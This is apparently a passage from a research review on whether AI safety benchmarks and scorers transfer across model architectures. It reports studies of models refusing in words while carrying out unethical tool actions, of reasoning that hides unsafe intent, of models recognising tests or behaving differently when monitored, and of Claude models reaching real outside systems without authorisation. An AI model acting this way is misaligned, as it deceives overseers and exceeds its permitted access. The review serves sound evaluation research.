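| Middle | 12 / 8 | 8 / 12 | 2.3 |
| High | 16 / 4 | 6 / 4 | 2.7 |

Overall, the established group passed 64% of the time and the new group 36%. This does not yet show DIF, because more of the established models are in the high band. The odds ratio removes that influence by comparing the groups within a band. In the middle band, the odds of passing are 12 to 8 for the established group and 8 to 12 for the new one, which gives a ratio of 2.25. The tester then combines the bands:

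$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

In band $k$, the established group has $A_k$ passes and $B_k$ fails, the new group has $C_k$ passes and $D_k$ fails, and $N_k$ is the total number of models. An $\hat\alpha$ of 1 would mean no DIF. Here $\hat\alpha$ is 2.5, so the odds of passing are about two and a half times as high for an established model as for a new model that refuses equally often.

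If group made no difference within bands, the established models would pass 27.3 times on average. They passed 32 times. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

Finally, the tester judges the size of the effect. Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, converts the ratio to $\Delta = -2.35 \ln \hat\alpha$. It treats absolute values below 1 as negligible and those above 1.5 as large enough to drop an item unless content experts can justify it. The invented item scores −2.1, which is large by this standard but not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even with 50 models in each group. Briggs's example uses much larger groups, of 755 girls and women and 745 boys and men.

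The test has little power to find non-uniform DIF, because one group's advantage in the low-ability band can cancel the other group's advantage in the high-ability band. A logistic regression that lets the effect of group vary with ability detects it better. Biased items also distort the total scores used for matching, so analysts often remove flagged items, match the models again and repeat the test. An item that is flagged again may still be unbiased, because it may draw on a second ability that legitimately belongs to the construct. Analysts have to read the item to decide whether it does.

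### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues applied this test to item-by-item results from HELM Safety, a public safety leaderboard hosted at Stanford. Three of its four refusal datasets told the models apart too poorly to be useful, because almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 0.67 and still separated the models. An answer counted as a pass only if both judge models gave it full marks. The final data covered 81 models and 398 items.

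They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three bands. With 398 items, some would seem to differ between developers by chance, so they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference and recorded the largest test statistic in each. They flagged an item only if its statistic in the real results exceeded 95% of those maxima. They also ran a logistic regression as a check, and compared closed models with open ones in the same ways.

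| How models were matched | OpenAI and Anthropic, Mantel–Haenszel | OpenAI and Anthropic, logistic | Closed and open, either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all items | 13 | 17 | 0 |
| Separate scores for three item types | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Separate scores for seven harm topics | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Scoring the direct, scenario and copyright requests separately removed nearly all the flags, as would happen if the single score had mixed several constructs. For example, two models could each pass 300 items, one by passing 280 of the 298 direct and scenario items and 20 of the 100 copyright items, the other by passing 210 and 90. They would fall in the same score band despite having a 20% and a 90% chance of passing a typical copyright item. If each profile were typical of its developer, the test would flag many copyright items, and perhaps some of the others in the opposite direction. Matching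 models on copyright scores would put these two in different bands for the copyright items, so they would no longer be compared on those items and the flags would disappear.

The correlations between the estimated traits behind the item types fit this explanation. The traits for direct and scenario requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60.

Real differences between the developers may still exist. Suppose one company had trained its models specifically to withhold song lyrics. Its models would earn higher copyright scores, and the analysis would then match them with the other company's most reluctant models. This would hide the effect of the training, because the matching score comes from the same items that the training affected. Also, the analysis could flag only very large differences, because eleven models spread over three bands leave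 about four per band. On the other hand, models from one developer share training methods, and Stewart and colleagues think this may have inflated the count of 13.

The comparison of closed and open models produced no flags, although closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507. This is possible because DIF concerns only differences that remain after matching. Closed models may be more disposed to refuse, or companies may run a filter in front of them that raises the pass rate on all items alike. The same two explanations would remain possible if diffusion models scored well below autoregressive ones and no item was flagged.

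Outsiders could run this audit only because HELM publishes each model's result on every item. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that without such data, evaluators have no principled way to diagnose failures of validity.

### Which constructs existing safety tests share

Configural invariance requires a test to reflect the same constructs in both groups, so evaluators first need to know which constructs it reflects in the established group. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark to estimate each language model's ability on that benchmark. They then looked for common factors behind those abilities, using the 134 language models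 with a valid score on every retained item.

One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three factors are refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both measure refusal strictness, and models' estimated abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal, belongs to the same factor with the sign reversed. Models that did well on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench tended to do worse on it, refusing more of its harmless requests (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01).

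An average over the eight benchmarks would therefore count refusal several times and partly offset it with over-refusal, so two architectures could have the same average for different reasons.

The third factor is harder to interpret. It rests on AdvBench, a list of plain harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, which concerns health questions. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by matching strings of text, so the factor may partly reflect that scoring method rather than a kind of harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries, not validated constructs, and say that they cannot cleanly decide between two dimensions and three.

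Their main analysis also assumes that each benchmark measures one ability, which Stewart and colleagues' results call into question for HarmBench. Because the study pooled all the models when it estimated the items, it does not test whether the same three factors would appear within each group. For example, refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones might be less closely linked in a new architecture, and the pooled factors would not show this.

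*BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) shows how a weaker model could get a misleading safety score. It fitted a multidimensional statistical model to the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks and recovered two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias usually grouped with safety benchmarks, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge that counts ignorance as safe, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning. An early diffusion model that reasoned poorly would probably look more prejudiced on BBQ and safer on WMDP than an established model, even if the two had the same dispositions.

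Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright items tracked safety much less closely than its other items did. This supports the HarmBench audit with a different set of models, although all of them date from March 2025 or earlier.

### Family-dependent items and close scores

If a few items favour one family, the effect on a ranking may be small overall but large where scores are close. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured this on five capability benchmarks, not safety benchmarks. They compared models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families, mostly variants that other people had uploaded.

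They split the uploaders into two halves. Using the models from one half, they estimated how much each item favoured some families over others after adjusting for ability. They kept the 50% of items with the smallest family effects, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. They then ranked the other half's models on those items, so that no uploader's models influenced the choice of items that ranked them. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random selections of items with the same size and mix.

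The overall rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.95. But among pairs of models from different families that originally scored within one percentage point of each other, 31–47% swapped places on four of the benchmarks, compared with only 11–25% when items were selected at random. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the two rates were about the same (34% and 35%).

Part of the effect was unrelated to family, since close pairs of models within a family also swapped places more often than under random selection. The effect was 7–18 points larger between families than within them on the four benchmarks. A different method of adjusting for ability reduced the excess over random selection from 17–29 points to 8–23. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, and labelling the items' content with two language models revealed no feature that distinguished the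 family-dependent items.

Zheng and Yang warn that a family label may combine architecture, training, data and uploaders' habits. These families consist mostly of ordinary autoregressive transformers, so items can evidently favour one group of models over another even when both generate text in the same way. The percentages may not apply to refusal, but the study gives a reason to distrust a one-point difference in harmful-response rate between two architectures until someone has checked whether it persists with different items. A 20-point difference would be much less sensitive to the choice of items.

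### When a new architecture offers only one or two models

All these methods compare groups, and a new architecture may have only one or two models. Suppose 16 of the 20 established models in a band pass an item, and the only diffusion model in that band fails it. One in five established models failed too, so this result is almost no evidence that the item works differently for diffusion models. Giving the diffusion model the same prompt 100 times would show whether it fails reliably, but not whether the cause was the architecture or something peculiar to that model, such as a gap in its training data. Evaluators cannot estimate group-level DIF from a single member of the group, however many items or repetitions they add.

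Stewart and colleagues compared only developers with at least eight models, a threshold they describe as a practical rule, not a validated minimum. Mo and colleagues' four diffusion models would fall below it, and two of the four are not independent, because LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA after further training.

Anyone can produce more models by fine-tuning an existing one, but related models are not independent subjects. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, call the mistake of treating them as independent "pseudo-replication". In survey statistics, $n$ subjects whose results correlate at $\rho$ carry about as much information about their group's average as

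$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

unrelated subjects. With 30 fine-tuned copies of one diffusion model and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.2 models. An analysis that counted them as 30 would report far too much certainty, and it would attribute the parent model's quirks to diffusion models in general.

Hardy and colleagues also measured what explained the variance in scores of over 4,000 models on a capability leaderboard. The contributor, a label that bundles together data, training methods and documentation, accounted for about 9% and architecture for about 4%. Many of the entries descend from a few base designs, so the 4% figure is little evidence of how much a radically different architecture would matter. The contributor effect is a potential problem for comparing architectures, because if a single laboratory makes all the models of a new design, the effects of contributor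 and architecture can't be separated. What looks like DIF between architectures could then be DIF between developers.

Small samples also weaken the estimates for established models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated benchmark results under 18,000 conditions. The classical estimation methods sometimes failed on very large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed.

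Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same fragility in real data. They split their models in half at random, picked the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half, and re-estimated the discrimination of those items in the other. The items retained only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that discouraged extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

An evaluator with only a few models can treat settings as the groups. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026), a University of Washington dissertation, does this with five models and 6,005 ways of formatting prompts. It finds that scores depend strongly on the format, that some models are more sensitive to it than others, and that a small set of tasks shifts in difficulty differently from the rest. A tester could do the same with a diffusion model's decoding orders and answer lengths. This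 would show which items depend on the settings within one model, but not whether the items measure the same thing in diffusion and autoregressive models.

### Person-fit statistics

A person-fit statistic, a method from educational testing, can be applied to a single test-taker. It measures how improbable someone's pattern of passes and fails is, given their overall ability. Examiners use it to look for cheating or careless answering, for instance when a candidate fails easy questions and passes hard ones.

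To apply it to a new architecture, an evaluator would estimate the items' difficulties and discriminations on established models, give the new model the same items, and estimate its $\theta$. The item response formula then gives a chance $P_j$ that an ordinary model at that level passes item $j$. With $x_j = 1$ for a pass and 0 for a fail, the log-likelihood of the pattern is

$$l_0 = \sum_j \left[x_j \ln P_j + (1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\right]$$

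The statistic $l_z$ is $l_0$ minus its expected value, divided by its standard deviation. Strongly negative values indicate a pattern that an ordinary model would rarely produce.

Suppose a model at a given level should have chances of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of passing four equally discriminating items. The probability that it passes only the first two is about 40%, and this pattern gives $l_z = 0.9$. The probability that it passes only the last two is 0.09%, and this pattern gives $l_z = -4.8$. Both patterns have the same total, but only the second gives grounds to doubt that the items work for that model as they do for others.

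Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well $l_z$ detects known changes in behaviour. They used 196 HarmBench items and set the cut-off so that it flagged 10% of ordinary models by mistake. They then used system prompts to make models act with maximum caution, either on every item or only on some. $l_z$ flagged 90% of runs when the caution applied to one category of harm, 97% when it applied only if a trigger phrase appeared, and 35% when it applied to every item.

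Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that uniform caution raised the estimated $\theta$ by a median of 1.69 units, enough to raise a model's chance of passing an item with $a = 1$ from 50% to 84%. The change still usually escaped detection, because the model looked like an ordinary model with a higher $\theta$. DIF analysis misses a shift common to all items for the same reason. Comparing a model's ability with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of these runs, but a newly released architecture has no earlier estimate.

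A flag also does not identify the cause of an unusual pattern, which could be the architecture, the training data, the sampler or the scorer. A cut-off of this kind would flag one established model in ten anyway. A flag is therefore a reason to read the answers to the surprising items, but it does not show whether the evaluation transfers.

The statistic is least informative for models with the best safety scores. A model that refuses every item can have only one response pattern, so that pattern can't be improbable given the model's total. An incapable model would therefore pass this check perfectly if the scorer counted its nonsense as refusal. Mo and colleagues' diffusion models gave harmful answers to only 0–3% of plain requests, which leaves few failures for judging any pattern.

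## Does the scorer read different systems' outputs alike?

All the methods above start from a table of passes and fails, which a scorer has to produce. The scorer can make mistakes, but for an evaluation to transfer, it has to make them at the same rates on the old and new systems. A DIF analysis can miss a difference in those rates if the difference affects every item.

### Five sets of prompts crossed with five scorers

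Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much a safety score depends on the scorer. They took five benchmarks that all derive their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, separated each one's prompts from its scorer, and tried all 25 combinations of prompts and scorer. They tested 13 open models: four standard chat models, three "abliterated" models (altered to stop refusing) and six other fine-tuned models. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers judged that same answer, so random variation in the answers cannot explain why the scorers disagreed.

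The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05). Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison only suggestive because the sample is small. The design also can't show which part of a scorer matters most.

The table shows how the five scorers judged the answers to one set of prompts, from the benchmark ForbiddenQuestions.

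| Scorer | What it looks for | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer without a refusal | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of policy violation | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer's 97% figure means it could hardly distinguish one model from another, on these or other prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell suspect that judges become outdated as models give longer and more nuanced refusals, and they recommend recalibrating the judges on current outputs. A change of architecture could suddenly cause the same mismatch between judges and outputs.

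The benchmarks also disagreed about some kinds of harm much more than others. If "privacy" means the same thing in two benchmarks, their rankings of models on privacy should agree more closely than one benchmark's rankings on privacy and, say, fraud. Of the ten categories, fraud (a correlation of 0.84 between benchmarks against 0.81 within them), adult content, physical harm and economic harm narrowly met this standard. Three others narrowly missed it. Privacy (0.29 against 0.69), political campaigning (0.37 against 0.76) and hate, harassment and violence (0.39 against 0.72) missed it by wide margins. The analysis is exploratory, but it suggests that a claim about privacy depends on the benchmark used, even without a new architecture.

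### How a scorer can misread an unfamiliar system

The models that Khan and Hadfield-Menell name are autoregressive transformers, so their study shows how much scorers disagree but not how they treat diffusion models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) comes closer by comparing automatic judges with people on answers from four open models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, HarmBench's judge correctly labelled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so refusals that are easy to judge were missing and these figures understate the judge's accuracy on ordinary output. But the filter was the same for both models, and both are transformers, so a judge's accuracy can evidently depend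 on which model wrote the answer even when the architecture stays the same.

One way a new architecture might make this worse is by refusing in an unfamiliar style. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the cases that divided their scorers most and found many answers that declined a request and then explained the topic anyway. Scorers with a broad rubric flagged these answers, while others passed them. Earlier work they cite found that an apologetic opening alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. A system that declines without apologising could therefore look more dangerous than an equally cautious one that apologises first.

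Partial answers cause a similar problem. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if it gave some relevant information with heavy caveats, even if the instructions would not have worked. JailbreakBench's scorer requires specific harmful details. The choice of rule matters little for a model that either refuses outright or answers in full, but it could determine the score of an early diffusion model that often gives partial answers.

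The score for incoherent text depends even more directly on the scoring rule. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), like SORRY-Bench, counts nonsense in the model's favour. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives its judge separate labels for gibberish and for gibberish that contains harmful elements. The first rule would count the garbled long answers from Mo and colleagues' diffusion models as safe, whereas the second would show how often those models had failed to answer at all.

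Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and one part can be safe when the other is not. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined 100 outputs from one such model. The paper's automatic classifier found unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer in 13 of them, and safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer in 5. People agreed with 15 of those 18 classifications. The verdict therefore depends on which part the scorer reads for about one output in six. A system without a written trace produces only an answer, so a fair comparison with a reasoning model requires scoring only the answers of both.

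Li and colleagues provide direct evidence from two diffusion models. They scored the models' answers with Llama Guard, a classifier built to detect unsafe text, and with GPT-4o-mini. They also had people check 200 answers from each dataset. The table gives the share of answers that each scorer counted as a successful attack.

| Model and attack | Llama Guard | GPT-4o-mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
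| LLaDA, disguised requests | 7.8% | 24.0% | 22.5% |
| Dream, disguised requests | 0.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| LLaDA, fixed text among the masks | 86.5% | 93.7% | 91.5% |
| Dream, fixed text among the masks | 70.4% | 99.2% | 90.0% |

On disguised requests, Llama Guard's rate for LLaDA was about a third of the rate people found. With fixed text among the masks, people judged LLaDA and Dream almost equally vulnerable, but Llama Guard rated Dream 16 points safer than LLaDA, and GPT-4o-mini rated it almost 6 points less safe.

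Part of the gap may come from different definitions. The human raters judged only whether the model had tried to refuse, so they would have counted a harmless answer that made no attempt to refuse as a successful attack, while Llama Guard might reasonably have rated it safe. Li and colleagues' figures show that scorers can disagree badly about diffusion models, but they report no such comparison for an autoregressive model, so we can't tell whether Llama Guard misreads diffusion models more than others.

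### When a system refuses in words and complies in action

Agents can also mislead a scorer by refusing in text while carrying out the request with a tool. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It tested 30 models on 108 unethical workplace requests, such as setting a recruitment filter to show only men. Each request came in five languages, with and without various kinds of social pressure, and under two system prompts, for a total of 194,400 runs. The models had 21 office tools, none harmful in itself. A judge model, o4-mini, read the request, the tested model's text and its tool calls together.

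In 16,822 runs, a model made a tool call that had real content and could change something. The judge classified 86.2% of these runs as compliance. In another 8.6%, the model refused or objected in words while its tool call carried out the harmful act. For example, Qwen3-14B objected that a bribe was illegal while attempting to pay it. When Bonás and colleagues replayed the calls from these contradictory runs in a simulated organisation, 69% of the runs changed its records.

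Counting tool calls would not solve the problem, because in 4.1% of the 16,822 runs the model used a tool defensively. For example, when MiniMax-M2.7 was told to delete evidence of a data breach, it reported the matter to the compliance department instead. A scorer that counted every tool call as carrying out the request would have marked this response as harmful.

Models differed widely in how often they refused or objected in words while still acting harmfully. The judge found 231 harmful actions by Llama-4-Scout, and the model had done this in 137 of them. A text-only scorer that relied on those words would have missed all 137 (59%), but only one of GPT-4.1's harmful actions.

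Bonás and colleagues also checked whether models that did no harm could use the tools. They paired 11 of the harmful requests with legitimate ones that needed the same operations. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its legitimate tasks and carried out none of the matched harmful requests, so inability cannot explain why it didn't carry them out.

### Correcting a rate for the scorer's mistakes

If an evaluator knows how often a scorer errs, simple algebra can correct the harmful-response rate. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that the scorer flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The flagged answers consist of the harmful ones it caught and the harmless ones it flagged by mistake:

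$$\text{observed} = \text{true}\times\text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{true})\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

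Suppose a scorer flags 100 of 1,000 answers from each of two systems, and its specificity is 0.95 for both. If its sensitivity is 0.90 for the first system, about 59 of that system's answers are harmful. The scorer flags 53 of them, along with 47 harmless answers. If its sensitivity is only 0.60 for the second system, perhaps because harmful advice is harder to recognise in clumsy prose, about 91 answers are harmful. The scorer flags 55 of them, along with 45 harmless answers. Both systems have a reported rate of 10%, but the second gives harmful answers about one and a half times as often.

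Specificity matters most when harmful answers are rare. With a specificity of 0.95, a system that never gave a harmful answer would still have 5% of its answers scored as harmful. If the observed rate is 3%, the formula gives a negative number, which usually means the specificity was measured on the wrong kind of answers. Mo and colleagues' diffusion models scored 0–3% on plain requests, so their scorer must have correctly labelled at least about 97% of the harmless answers to those requests.

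### Why both error rates have to come from the new system

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the new system gives harmful answers more or less often than the old one, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They think this assumption is reasonable when the judge and its instructions don't change. But if the judge's verdicts depend on style as well as harm, its error rates can differ on a new system even with the same instructions.

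*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates on one model's answers can be badly wrong for another's, though it used biology questions rather than safety tests. Mistral Large judged whether answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 were correct. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by the denominator of the correction, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. It was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

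Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. This correction made the error larger and the estimate misleadingly precise. With separate error rates for each model, the estimate was close to zero, but its interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Measuring the error rates separately exposed the problem but didn't solve it, because the judge was too inaccurate on Gemma's answers for the formula to recover the true difference. Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim in such cases.

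To measure both rates, people have to label answers from the new system, including answers that the scorer passed. If they check only the flagged answers, they will find false alarms but no missed harmful answers. They also need enough harmful and harmless answers. A system that gives harmful answers 2% of the time produces only about ten in 500 attempts. If the scorer catches eight of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. A tester could obtain more harmful answers by attacking the system, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy also changes with the type of attack, so the measured rates might not apply to plain requests.

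The number of harmless examples matters too. If people label 200 harmless answers and estimate a specificity of 0.95, the uncertainty is about three percentage points either way. With an observed rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 0.90, that uncertainty alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 9.1%. This range is wider than the gap between the two systems in the worked example.

Bonás and colleagues' correction shows how a small sample affects real results. One of them labelled 83 Portuguese cases without knowing which model had produced them, and the team used that person's disagreements with the judge to adjust the judge's totals. Across the 16,822 runs, the estimated share that were harmful fell from 94.8% to 82.5%, with an interval of 69% to 93%. The share in which the model refused in words but acted harmfully rose from 8.6% to 12.9%, with an interval of 5% to 24%. They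 warn that even these intervals assume that error rates from one person's Portuguese labels hold in the other languages and conditions.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared a judge's labels with a person's on 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Cohen's kappa for whether an answer gave harmful help was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in the mixture. Agreement was somewhat lower outside English but still high, so errors in judging Chinese answers are unlikely to explain large differences between the languages. An evaluator with human labels for both autoregressive and diffusion outputs could make the same comparison.

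### Whether rankings survive a change of scorer

An evaluator who only wants to know which of several systems is safest might not care about the exact rates of unsafe behaviour. A scorer can still rank the systems correctly if it is better than chance and has the same error rates on every system.

Several studies support this. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean benchmark for models that handle images, combined the verdicts of two judges in four ways. On one part of the benchmark, the average attack success rate was 33% according to one judge alone and 24% according to the other, but the most and least vulnerable of the 12 models were the same under all four rules. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests AI for robots and other physical systems, rescored five models with two further judges. No score changed by more than 1.5 points, and only models that had started within 1.9 points of one another changed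 places. Its judges used reference answers and fixed criteria, which probably helped.

In every combination Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked, Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest of the 13 models, and two abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. The models in between moved much more, and one fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places. Some of that movement came from changing the prompts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) removed that influence by keeping the answers and the judge model fixed and changing only the wording of the judge's instructions.

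Zhang wrote 12 versions of the judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and applied them to six models' answers to HarmBench. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13% to 38%, but it was the least safe model every time. GLM-5's rate was higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's with one wording (7.9% against 5.8%) but lower with another (15.0% against 16.8%). On average, the order of about one pair of models in 18 differed between two wordings. When Zhang also used three judge models, the order differed for one pair in eight. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which wording was right.

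The change of wording reversed the order of GLM-5 and Claude, so it affected the verdicts on the two models differently. Making the judge stricter or more lenient to the same degree for both would have preserved their order. A larger difference in how the scorer treats two architectures could reverse a larger gap. Suppose an autoregressive model gives harmful answers 10% of the time and a diffusion model 15%. If the scorer has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the autoregressive model, it reports a rate of 13.5%. If it has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.98 on the diffusion model, it reports 9.2%, so the diffusion model looks safer.

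Trying several scorers would expose this error only if they made different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some types of request on which its scorers agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. If every available scorer mistook a diffusion model's garbled but harmful answers for refusals, the model would rank too high on safety whichever scorer the evaluator chose.

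## Does behaviour under test stand for behaviour outside it?

Even a perfect scorer can judge only what a system does during the test. Most people who cite a safety score want to know what the system will do with real users, so they have to assume that it behaves the same way in both settings. That assumption fails if the system recognises a test and acts differently because of it. A system that mistakes real work for a test can also do harm, and such mistakes make test results harder to interpret.

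### How recognition distorts a score

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) distinguishes "evaluation awareness", the ability to recognise a test, from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. A model that recognised every test but behaved no differently would still earn a meaningful score.

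Let $q_{\text{test}}$ be the share of test runs in which a system takes itself to be under test, and $q_{\text{use}}$ the share of ordinary runs in which it wrongly does so. Let $h_1$ be its harmful-response rate when it thinks it is being tested, and $h_0$ its rate when it does not. If the requests are otherwise alike,

$$\text{rate in test} - \text{rate in use} = (q_{\text{test}} - q_{\text{use}})(h_1 - h_0)$$

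The gap is zero if the system behaves the same either way, and also if it suspects a test equally often in both settings.

Suppose an autoregressive model and a diffusion model both give harmful answers to 4% of the items in a safety test, and to 1% of the items they recognise as a test. The autoregressive model recognises 20% of the items and the diffusion model 90%. The autoregressive model must then give harmful answers to 4.75% of the items it does not recognise, and the diffusion model to 31%. If neither ever mistakes ordinary work for a test, those are also their rates in use. Person-fit statistics might well fail to reveal the problem, because the diffusion model's results could look like those of an ordinary model that refuses nearly everything.

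### How often models suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure does not show that the model was convinced it was being tested, or that it acted differently. But at that rate, only about 20 of 500 runs would show how the model behaves when it does not consider the possibility. Even if the model did nothing harmful in those 20, its true rate of harmful behaviour in such runs could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

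Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2, which cheema quotes from the document that accompanied the model, is 43%, but it comes from a different procedure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activations reviews transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The figure is the share of transcripts that score 6 or more, meaning that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. For earlier Claude models, the share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

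The 43% and the 96% can both be right, since a model can suspect a test without that influencing its choice, and the two organisations used different scenarios. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't make clear how common the awareness is, and gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. Awareness could make the model's choice safer or more harmful than it would otherwise have been.

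If recent models from one developer differ by 11 points, an evaluator has little reason to assume that a new architecture recognises tests as often as the models used to validate a benchmark. A new design may also receive different cues. A diffusion model's network processes the row of masks together with the prompt, so if every test uses 1,024 masks and the product uses 256, the length alone distinguishes a test from normal use. The model could use that difference only if its training had linked long rows to testing, and running the test with the product's settings removes the cue.

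Measuring whether a model recognises that it is being tested is harder across architectures. A tool that detects this recognition from a transformer's activations must be validated again on a state-space model. Bosco and Srinivasan successfully transferred a harm detector, so transferring a recognition detector is worth trying, but representations of harm and of being tested may not transfer equally well.

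### Whether recognition changes what models do

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in production (real use). The agents worked on long tasks and had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations than in comparable production situations. If the situations really were comparable, the tests made these models look less safe than they were in use. People usually worry about the opposite, that models will behave more safely when they recognise a test.

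The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the evaluation. An agent that thinks it is being tested for persistence, for example, might push past a warning that it would heed in ordinary use. To check the cause, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

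The null result is weak evidence of invariance if the models already suspected a test, because announcing it can then change their view in only a few runs. If a model recognises 96% of tests, and recognition cuts its rate of harmful actions from 50% to 10%, announcing the test would affect only the remaining 4% of runs and lower the overall rate by 1.6 points, which most experiments would miss. Making the test harder to recognise would reveal much more of the effect.

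The result about objectives also means that we cannot predict the direction of the error from the recognition rate alone. Two architectures might each recognise 90% of tests, but if one usually guessed that the test was about caution and the other usually guessed persistence, their scores could err in opposite directions.

Other work has found that models do respond to being observed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier joint research with OpenAI as demonstrating that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects models' behaviour. UK AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The effect probably depends on the model, the task and what the model believes the observer wants, so an estimate from one kind of system is a poor substitute for measuring the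 effect in another.

### When models take real systems for simulated ones

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

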